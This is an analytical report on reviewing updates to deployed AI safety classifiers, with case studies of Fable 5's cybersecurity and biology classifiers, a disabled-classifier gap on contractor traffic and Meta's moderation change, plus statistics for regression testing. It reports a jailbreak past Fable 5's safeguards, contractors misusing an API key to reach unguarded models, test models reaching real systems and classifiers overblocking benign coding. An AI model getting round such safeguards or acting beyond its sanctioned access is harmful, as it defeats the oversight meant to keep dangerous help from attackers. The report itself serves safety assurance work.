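The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to the dates reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By then, SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of companies.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
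| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

The January standards are the most promising place for a rule on classifier updates. A company could use them to require a second person's approval for any threshold change, and its internal team and auditor could then check whether staff complied. But the published commitments don't require such a rule. If a standard covered only the classifier's performance on the day of an audit, a company could meet it with a version that it replaced a week later.

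The accord is voluntary and sets no binding deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding."

### Which updates trigger a review?

| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers a duty | When the work is due | Would a classifier update count? |
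|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | User-to-user and search services, including some chatbots | A significant change to design or operation | Before the change | Yes, for retraining or a moved threshold that materially affects protection from illegal content |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | A functionality likely to have a critical impact on identified risks | Before deployment | Probably not, unless the provider replaces much of its moderation system |
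| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | High-risk AI systems | A substantial modification | A new conformity assessment for the modified system | Not for an ordinary chatbot; possibly if the classifier is part of a high-risk system |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A materially weaker case for accepting the risk | Before release for deliberate model changes; otherwise within a reasonable time | Yes, if protection falls far enough, but perhaps only afterwards |
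| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | Only if the change amounts to a substantial modification, which large developers define in their frameworks |
| Anthropic's 2024 plan | Anthropic, without binding it | A newly discovered jailbreak | During the response | Retraining calls for testing; the plan doesn't mention thresholds |
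| OpenAI's 2025 framework | OpenAI's most capable models | A significant change that makes the Safeguards Report inapplicable | Before deployment | A large weakening might; routine retraining probably not |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Models that reach a critical capability level | Deployment of such a model | Before general release | No explicit trigger after release |
| White House accord | Six signatories | None specific to changes | Internal standards by January 31, 2027 | Only if a company's own standards include it |

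In the United States, none of these laws requires a review before a developer retrains a biology classifier or raises its threshold, unless the developer's SB 53 framework requires one. The EU and UK laws don't require a prior review either for a standalone chatbot that doesn't search the web, can't generate pornography and has no high-risk use. The EU code may require a new report on the model, but possibly only after the change. Governments can act after a release, as the US government's part in the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows, but by then users have had access to the model.

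OSHA's rule for chemical plants requires the employer to review any covered change that is not a replacement in kind, and the review establishes whether the change is dangerous. Most AI rules, by contrast, apply only if a change is significant, critical or material, and a developer has to test the update to find that out. A developer that checked only complaints and the flag rate could double the miss rate and believe that no duty applied.

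## What happened when deployed safety classifiers were changed?

Few rules require developers to report classifier updates, so outsiders mostly know about the updates that companies chose to describe. Four cases have enough detail to examine. Anthropic retrained two of Claude Fable 5's classifiers in the summer of 2026, one to block more and the other to block less. It also disclosed that a setting had kept its classifiers from running on its contractors' traffic for eleven months. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised the confidence its systems need to remove a post automatically.

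### Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier

SC Media reported that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards at launch ran a probe and then a classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifiers on prohibited exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated red-teaming tools. Anthropic judged in the model's system card that breaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult", though not impossible.

Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. On June 12, the government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls took effect immediately and barred Anthropic from serving foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable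 way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic didn't say whether it had retrained the probe, the second stage or both, or whether it had also changed a threshold.

The new version got more outside attention than most updates. Anthropic went through the evidence with the government and with Amazon, and researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This praise covers both versions, so it doesn't establish that the update improved anything. It was also made public by Anthropic, whose product CAISI was testing. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access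 to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the suspension.

The only figure Anthropic published for the update is that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

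The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 99%, or the old classifier's block rate on the same attempts. It also has no figures on whether the new version still catches the other attacks the old one caught. That is a serious omission for a retrained classifier, since negative flips can occur far from the behaviour the developer was trying to fix.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but didn't say how much more often. The detailed policy it published after the relaunch lists debugging and secure coding as benign uses, which the classifiers aren't intended to block at all. The update therefore added errors on uses where every block is either a mistake or deliberately accepted to keep a safety margin.

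A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief described the safeguards as a heavy burden. In the practitioner's tests, legitimate security prompts triggered them significantly more often than the 5% "false-positive rate" the practitioner attributed to Anthropic, and ordinary terms such as CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) frequently sent a query to Opus 4.8. This misreads Anthropic's figure, which was that safeguards triggered in under 5% of all sessions. A security team's sessions should trigger a cybersecurity classifier far more often than the average user's. The complaint still helps show whom a wide safety margin burdens, but measuring the effect of the June update would require matching results from the previous version.

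### How serious was the Amazon finding?

The government thought the report justified immediate export controls, but Anthropic regards the finding as minor. Anthropic gave the tasks to less capable models and found that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique gave access only to probably harmless work within the safety margin.

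These tests are good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a prompt that works on easy tasks might also work on harder ones that only Fable 5 can do. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no such capability, but it hasn't described how hard anyone tried to extend the technique. Its account also leaves out the government's reasoning.

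After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. If it adds nothing beyond existing tools, they stop scoring and grade the finding "informational". By Anthropic's account, weaker public models could match every output in the Amazon finding, so it would probably get this grade, the lowest on the scale, even though it led to two models being withdrawn from all users. Readers could take this as evidence that the government overreacted or as a reason to doubt the developer's own scale.

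To guard against that suspicion, the scale lets assessors raise a grade above the calculated score, for instance because no fix is available soon, but not lower it. The scale also makes severity depend on the date. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, an imaginary jailbreak finds Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability disclosed in December 2021. The jailbreak is serious if it happens that month but scores zero today, now that every scanner detects the flaw.

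The fallback model makes the 99% figure harder to interpret. When the new classifier blocks the technique on Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. Opus 4.8 may refuse, and it has its own safeguards. But if Anthropic is right about what weaker models can do, blocking these requests on Fable 5 does little to hinder an attacker. The update would mainly be useful for stopping people who try to extend the technique to harder tasks, which the 99% figure doesn't measure.

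### Fable 5's biology classifier

The August update went in the opposite direction. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate people with ordinary questions. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it developed a more precise classifier.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, then retrained the classifier on data generated from the revised rules. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and give more help with clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Anthropic said it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

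Experts inside and outside Anthropic commented on the changes to the rules. Reviewing the rules is worthwhile because a mistake in them would spread through all the training data. But a classifier can still fail to learn good rules well, and Anthropic doesn't mention any outside test of the retrained classifier itself.

Anthropic's June promises to the US government may not have required an independent test of the biology update. Anthropic had offered early access to new frontier models and their safeguards, and had said it would share safeguards built in response to significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse so that the government could test them independently. The update did not accompany a new model, and it responded to complaints about false positives. From a safety point of view, these promises are the wrong way round, because a classifier that Anthropic tightens after an attack gets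 an independent test, while one that it loosens for convenience might not.

In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for either the old or the new classifier. It says it verified that the new one would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, which could be true of a classifier that catches 99% of such requests or one that catches 90%.

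Anthropic could have found out more by checking a sample of the stored requests that the old classifier blocked and the new one lets through. It may have done so, in which case outsiders would learn far more from just the sample size and the number of harmful requests in it than from the word "generally".

The diagram in the announcement makes the change look simpler than it was. It shows requests along a line from benign to harmful, with the classifier's boundary moving towards the harmful end. That is a fair picture of raising a threshold, but retraining could also make the classifier miss some clearly harmful requests. Anthropic also says the classifier became better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones, which a single boundary moving along a fixed line can't represent.

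The 85% figure also doesn't reflect the change in the biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, because it measures only the number of fallbacks, not what each one withholds. A person whose virology question still triggers the classifier now gets an answer from a newer and presumably more capable model. The announcement doesn't compare the two models, and that comparison is needed to judge the change.

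Anthropic published one of its regular Risk Reports on August 14, a week after the update, but the report covered events only up to July 15 and so did not include the update.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers to block biological weapons content. It had tested the classifiers with automated evaluations and red-teaming, and promised to keep monitoring whether its safeguards were sufficient. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

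According to The Next Web's account of the August Risk Report, a flag meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging on this traffic. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. They had been vetted by outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people the classifiers were meant to stop. According to a footnote in the report, someone planning an attack could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer.

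No review caught the problem for most of a year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was an obvious opportunity to catch it. The report lists "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the company's protections, and rates the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". At the time, 50,000 people had an exemption that Anthropic didn't know it had granted. The company later wrote that the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now rates the February risk as low instead of very low.

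A chemical plant with proper bypass control would have had a list of every disabled barrier and a date for restoring each one. Anthropic had a vetting process for exemptions, but such a process can only screen exemptions that someone requests, and the software applied these automatically.

Because the flag had disabled logging, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in every message that a human had sent in the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

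| Source of flagged transcripts | Flagged | Reported as read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

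The 378 red-teaming transcripts are the weak point in this review. Anthropic had good reason to set most of them aside, because red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things. But a red-teaming job was also how Anthropic thought an attacker could have got in, and such an attacker's questions would look like any other red-teamer's. Anthropic read 30 of the transcripts at random and found no problems, which still leaves room for up to about a tenth of the 378 to be a problem. Comparing each transcript with the contractor's assigned task might have revealed more than reading a random sample.

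The scan may have missed conversations. Sonnet 5 flagged about 9 transcripts per million exchanges, while the live classifier system on Sonnet 4.5 flagged about 500 exchanges per million. At that rate, the live system would have flagged about 66,500 exchanges in the contractor traffic. The comparison is rough because one transcript can contain many exchanges, contractors don't behave like ordinary users, and most of the 66,500 flags would have been false positives. Still, the review seems to have used a much narrower filter than the one that was switched off, and The Next Web reports no miss rate for it. The scan also covered only what humans typed, so it could have missed attacks in which the question looks innocent but the reply is dangerous.

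The argument from short conversations is also open to challenge. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) questions Anthropic's general view that sustained help is what makes the difference to a weapons project. Someone stuck on a single step may need only one good answer. He still thinks Anthropic was right to worry mainly that a mistake this large makes other undiscovered mistakes more likely. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them without a jailbreak.

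An example soon occurred on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider tipped off Anthropic about contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks by then.

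Anthropic has since said, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than intended. These controls might prevent a repeat, but they may not cover contractor traffic. Anthropic announced them after a separate set of incidents, in which models being tested without cybersecurity safeguards reached real computer systems.

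The same document describes a procedure much closer to management of change than anything Anthropic has published about its classifiers. It covers reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise during training. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month, wrote a specification for them to meet, and required every repaired environment to be recertified before use. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems, but some reviewers dismissed genuine flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Staff who read flagged transcripts can also dismiss genuine flags.

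### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

Meta raised the confidence threshold for a live moderation system, then published figures for both false positives and false negatives. Its experience is useful here, although its moderation classifiers score what people post and so aren't safety classifiers in the sense used for chatbots.

On January 7, 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would narrow what its automated systems looked for. The systems had been looking for violations of all Meta's rules, but would now focus on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. It would also require much higher confidence before its systems took content down. Kaplan justified the changes by saying that Meta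 had been removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

Meta made the decision itself. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, criticised the process that April. The board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its regular procedure, and that there was no public information on whether Meta had first assessed the effects on human rights.

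Meta published its first results in May 2025, in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*. It measures harmful content by prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. It estimates prevalence by having people check a sample of views, including views of posts that no classifier flagged.

| Measure | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken enforcement in the United States | Baseline | Down by about half |
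| Bullying and harassment on Facebook, per 10,000 views | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 |
| Violent and graphic content on Facebook, per 10,000 views | 6 to 7 | About 9 |

Meta said that prevalence had stayed largely unchanged in most areas, and called these two increases small. They are small as a share of everything people see, but violent and graphic content rose by between 29% and 50%, depending on where in the range it started. The bullying figures are so close together that the true increase could be anything from zero to a third.

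It's hard to say how much of this came from the higher confidence requirement, because Meta changed several things at once, including what its systems looked for and its rules on hateful speech. Meta attributed the bullying increase to a spike in violating posts in March, and the increase in violent content partly to more such posts and partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Raising the threshold for only a random group of posts could have isolated the effect. Neither document gives the old or new thresholds, or the number of harmful posts that the old settings would have removed.

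Even with these gaps, Meta's figures show both sides of the trade-off. An AI developer would struggle to use the same random sampling for its most dangerous categories. Violent posts account for several views in every 10,000, so a random sample of a million views contains hundreds of them. If one request in a million sought serious help with a biological weapon, a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none. For such rare requests, a developer has to build a test set of harmful requests, and outsiders have to trust that it resembles what real attackers do.

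### Relying on the companies' own accounts

In both Fable 5 updates, Anthropic put a number on the error it was trying to reduce and described the other in words.

| Update | Error the company set out to reduce | The other error |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, cybersecurity | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked | Harmless requests flagged "more often" |
| Fable 5, biology | Fallbacks down by about 85% | Classifier would "still generally trigger" |
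| Meta, automatic removal | Mistakes in the United States down by about half | Prevalence published by category |

This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic was hiding anything. Teams measure what they are working on and use announcements to tell users about improvements. An exact miss rate might also help attackers decide whether to try again. That is some reason to withhold the rate for biological weapons, but it can't explain why Anthropic gave no figure for the extra coding requests that the June classifier flagged.

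Outsiders also played a large part in finding problems. Amazon researchers found the way around the cybersecurity classifier, and a tip revealed the contractors' misuse of the API key. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's August report that the UK's AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than the company's other sources. A developer that uses only its own team to test a new classifier is probably leaving out the people best able to find its flaws.

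A later episode shows how easily a company can miss things in its own records. Anthropic investigated and reported three incidents in which models under test had reached real systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Nothing similar prompted it to recheck its review of the contractor conversations.

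METR reviewed part of the August Risk Report in October, but the classifier gap was outside the review's scope. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument about models acting against the company's wishes. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing and METR didn't change any conclusions. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of these reports since April 29, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

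Four cases are too few to estimate how often an update weakens a classifier. Companies don't announce most routine retrainings, and unnoticed failures go unreported. Even if one update in three did serious damage, two in a row would avoid it 4 times in 9, and the published evidence doesn't establish that either Fable 5 update avoided it. The cases do show that particular failures are possible. Given the contractor gap, developers can't reasonably assume that a classifier with excellent test results is receiving all the traffic it should.

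The record also relies heavily on one company, Anthropic. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic's prominence here partly reflects its willingness to disclose. That prominence does not show that OpenAI or Google has fewer problems of this kind.

The nearest Google case is the Perspective API, built by its Jigsaw unit, where outsiders measured the effects of changes. They could rescore old prompts and count the changed decisions because the service returned a score for any text. A Fable 5 user learns only whether a request fell back. Users could still measure changes in false positives without Anthropic's help by saving a fixed set of harmless prompts and recording which ones fall back after each update. Measuring misses the same way would mean sending hundreds of dangerous requests, which Anthropic's monitoring ought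 to treat as an attack.

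## How much testing shows that an update has not weakened a classifier?

Unlike an outsider, a developer can run thousands of dangerous requests through the old and new versions of its own classifier. It then needs a rule for deciding whether the new version is good enough to release. An obvious rule is to release it unless the test shows a statistically significant drop in the catch rate (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags), but a worse test makes this rule easier to pass.

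### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose the old version catches 95 of 100 harmful items and the new one catches 90. The new version misses six items that the old one caught and catches one that the old one missed. Misses have doubled, but McNemar's test, a standard test for two classifiers scored on the same items, gives a p-value of 0.125. This means that a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight if each version were equally likely to be right where they disagree. The usual cut-off for significance is 0.05, so the update passes. On a test of five items, it would pass even if the old version caught all five and the new one missed all five (p = 0.0625).

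Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, give an example in which an update has lost 20 points of performance, the developer will tolerate a loss of 5, and the test is so small that its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is 10 points. They calculate that a rule that blocks an update only when the test detects harm releases this one about 56% of the time, while a rule that requires evidence of a loss below 5 points releases it less than once in 1,000 attempts.

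China's medical device regulator uses a rule of the weaker kind. A manufacturer that retrains a device on new data needs a new review only if performance differs significantly from the last registered version, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026). Unless the regulator also sets a minimum test size, a manufacturer with little test data is more likely to avoid a review. A manufacturer with a lot of data may need one even for a small improvement.

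### Setting a margin

In non-inferiority testing, the developer first chooses a margin, like the 3 points in the patient monitor example. The test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least that much, and the update passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss is below the margin. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes a case in which a new drug and an old one perform identically in a trial, but the new drug still fails because the interval is too wide.

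The same thing can happen to the retrained classifier from earlier. On 1,000 harmful items, it missed 30 that its predecessor caught and caught 30 that its predecessor missed:

estimated loss = (30 − 30) / 1,000 = 0

standard error = √(30 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.77 points

upper limit on the loss = 0 + 1.645 × 0.77 = 1.3 points

The 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% limit. The update therefore meets a 2-point margin but fails a 1-point margin, even though the measured loss is zero. At the stricter one-sided 97.5% level that the FDA typically uses for drugs, the limit is 1.5 points and the results are the same. If the losses and gains differ, the developer subtracts (lost − gained)² / 1,000 from the 60 under the square root.

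Failing the 1-point margin doesn't mean that the new version is worse. With 1,000 items, a version exactly as good as its predecessor would pass only about 36% of the time. To raise that chance, called the power of the test, to 80%, the developer needs more items:

items needed = (1.645 + 0.84)² × share of verdicts that change / margin²

If 6% of verdicts change, as here, and the margin is 1 point, the test needs 6.18 × 0.06 / 0.01², or about 3,700 harmful items. Halving the margin quadruples that number.

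| Margin | Items needed if 6% of verdicts change | Items needed if 2% change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 930 | 310 |
| 1 point | 3,700 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 points | 14,800 | 4,900 |

The test needs fewer items when fewer verdicts change, because an item on which both versions agree adds nothing to the difference between them. For the same reason, the developer should test both versions on the same items. With a separate set of 1,000 items for each version, the standard error would be 0.97 points instead of 0.77.

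*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the same fact to reduce labelling. People label only a sample of the items on which the versions disagree, which took a median of 327 labels in the paper's experiments, compared with 2,906 for labelling items at random. If the versions disagree on a smaller share of items than the margin, no labels are needed, because the loss can't exceed the disagreement. That shortcut is dangerous for rare harms in ordinary traffic. In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests were harmful and the old version caught 95 of them. A new version that missed all 100 but otherwise agreed with the old one would change only 95 verdicts in a million and easily pass, so the developer has to apply the method to a set of harmful requests.

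A margin in percentage points can allow more extra misses than it seems to. A 1-point margin allows a fifth more misses for a classifier that misses 5% of harmful items, but doubles the number for one that misses 1%. It's therefore better to decide how many extra misses would be tolerable for each kind of harm and work out the margin from that.

The FDA also warns that two drugs can look similar in a trial because neither worked. Similarly, if the harmful items in a classifier test are so blatant that any version would catch them, a badly weakened classifier passes with no measured loss. The developer can check for this by testing the old version with its threshold raised, which can only add misses. If this weakened version also passes, the items are too easy.

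### A test with no misses

A new version that catches every item in a test could still have a miss rate above zero. The "rule of three" gives an approximate upper limit on that rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of roughly 3/n. A version with no misses in 300 items could therefore still have a miss rate of about 1%.

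The rule also gives the number of attempts needed to support a claimed block rate. After its June update to Fable 5, Anthropic said that its classifier blocked over 99% of attempts using one technique. To support such a claim, a developer would need about 300 attempts with no misses, or about 470 with one.

These limits hold only if the test items are independent, and in test sets for safety classifiers they often aren't. Suppose the 300 items are 30 rewordings each of ten jailbreaks, perhaps written by a language model. If the classifier treats every rewording of a jailbreak alike, the developer has in effect tested only ten items. Even if the classifier catches all ten, it could still miss about a quarter of all such jailbreaks. The paired calculation has the same weakness, so a developer should count distinct attacks as well as prompts.

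### Small losses add up

If a developer allows each update to lose up to 1 point, the catch rate could fall from 95% to 85% over ten updates, tripling misses from 5 to 15 in every 100. A loss of the full 10 points is unlikely with honest testing, because a version that had lost a full point would pass only 5% of the time. But on the 3,700-item test, a version that had lost half a point would pass about one time in three, and ten such updates would lower the catch rate to 90%.

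Medical researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. Drug B can be slightly worse than drug A and still pass a trial against it, and drug C can then do the same against drug B. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled evidence for the older drug.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated bio-creep in retrained medical devices. They scored each version on sensitivity, which is the same as the catch rate, and on specificity, the share of harmless cases that the device correctly leaves alone. To be acceptable, a version had to be better than the comparison version on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The researchers then compared six approval policies:

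- **Fixed** never approves an update.
- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Reset** tests each update against the last approved version.
- **Baseline** tests each update against the first version.
- **BAC** tests each update against every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals over a period.
- **BABR** does the same, but allows more approvals after a version has proved better than earlier ones.

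In one scenario, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. In another, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
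| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Device becomes useless | 71.1% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last version failed in the first scenario, where the Reset policy approved about nine updates on average and the device lost about 7 points on both measures. In the second scenario, comparing only with the first version failed because a device that had improved well beyond its starting point could lose most of that gain and still pass. The policies that compared each update with all earlier approved versions did well in both scenarios.

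A classifier developer can get most of this protection by comparing each update with both the last version and a fixed baseline, much as the FDA asks. The baseline could be the version tested most thoroughly before the guarded model's release. When a later version proves better than the baseline, it should become the new baseline. Otherwise, a classifier that has learned to block a year's worth of new jailbreaks could lose all of that ability and still match the original baseline.

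The developer has to keep the baseline's weights and run them on the current test set, because a score on last year's items isn't comparable with a score on the current ones. For a probe, the developer may also have to keep the old version of the guarded model.

Strict approval can delay good updates. In a scenario where every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under BAC and 79.0% under blind approval. For a safety classifier, that gap would mean more harmful requests getting through while a better version awaited approval. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of performance. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

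### When conditions change

The main results assume that the device is always used on the same kind of patient. When the researchers made the ranking of versions change over time, BAC averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for keeping the first version. Versions that looked better on past data had become worse by the time they were in use.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried to deal with this by running several approval policies side by side and giving more weight to those that had recently done well. The method could also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If conditions change by no more than a set amount at each step, the method keeps the average loss below that penalty plus a margin.

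Feng tested the method in four simulations. In the most hostile one, the population changed each time a repeated significance test approved an update, so that the newly approved version immediately performed poorly. The policy based on that test did poorly there but well under stable conditions, while a policy designed for hostile changes did well there but poorly under stable conditions. A version of Feng's method that chose among 12 policies did at least as well as the best single policy in all four simulations.

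Feng also showed on real data that a model can get worse if nobody updates it. A model trained to predict star ratings from Yelp reviews written in January 2008 had an average error of 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 by 2018.

This method would be difficult to copy for a safety classifier because it needs fresh, correctly labelled cases from current use at every step, and developers have very few of these for the most dangerous requests. Whenever the classifier declined to predict, the developer would also have to block the request or pass it to a stronger classifier or a person, and each option has drawbacks.

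### Testing until something passes

A 5% chance of approving a bad update applies to one test of one candidate. Developers usually train many candidates, with different data mixes or settings. If 20 candidates are unfit for release and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent. Versions of the same classifier tend to make similar errors, so the true chance will usually be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 100 unfit candidates, a developer that released any candidate that passed made a bad release 97.5% of the time.

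Merely picking the candidate with the best score has a similar effect. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) studied developers' practice of choosing an update on validation data and accepting it if it scores any higher than the current model on the same data. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the current model, or were worse, on data set aside from the start. Among updates with a validation gain of half a point or less, the figure was between 38% and 64%. Choosing the update on one part of the validation data, judging it on another and requiring the gain to exceed a margin reduced the overall rate to 1.7% or less.

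Reusing a test set from one update to the next is harder to avoid, because good test examples of harmful content are scarce. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer that tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change passed, and when one did, it made further changes in the same direction. It got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the test results suggested that AUC (another name for AUROC) had improved by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

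So besides hiding the scores, the developer has to make each test stricter to allow for the number of attempts. The simplest way is to divide the 5% allowance by the number of candidates, which gives 0.25% each for 20 candidates. This works, but with a 1-point margin it raises the number of harmful items needed from about 3,700 to 8,000. Feng and colleagues found less wasteful ways to divide the allowance, for example by passing on what an approved update didn't use. In a simulation with 15 tests and mostly good updates, these methods approved between 4.5 and 5.5 updates on average, while simple division approved two.

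Developers can save resources by using one set of items to choose a candidate and a sealed set to test only that candidate. If the candidate fails, the developer keeps the old version and needs new items, or a stricter test planned in advance, before trying again. As under the FDA's plans, the team that trains the classifier shouldn't have access to the sealed set. Liu and Yu describe a version of this arrangement from China's device regulator, in which an independent laboratory tests devices on data that the manufacturer can't see. The regulator encourages this but doesn't require it.

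Another option is to generate new test data for each update. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a method that tests every proposed version on newly simulated data and limits the chance of ever deploying a bad one, however many updates there are. A language model could similarly write new harmful prompts for each classifier update, but the guarantee would cover only the kinds of prompt it produced.

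### What the average hides

Suppose the 1,000 harmful items cover ten kinds of harm, with 100 items each. If the 30 items that the new version no longer catches are all about toxins, and the 30 that it newly catches are all about other subjects, the catch rate for toxins has fallen by 30 percentage points even though the overall catch rate hasn't changed.

Testing each kind of harm separately makes the problem worse if the developer uses the "no significant difference" rule. People who test many groups usually apply a stricter significance level to each one to avoid false alarms, which makes a real loss harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that was slightly past the allowed loss in one group and fine in all the others. Under the rule, the update passed 92.7% of the time with one group in the test and 99.7% with 32 groups. When every group had to pass a non-inferiority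 test instead, the update passed 2.6% of the time with 32 groups.

That test doesn't need a stricter level for each group, because an update that is too weak on toxins still has to pass the toxins test. But good updates fail more often. If an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten groups, and the results are independent, it has an 11% chance of passing in all ten. To raise that to 80% with a 1-point margin, the developer would need about 8,000 harmful items per group, or 80,000 in total.

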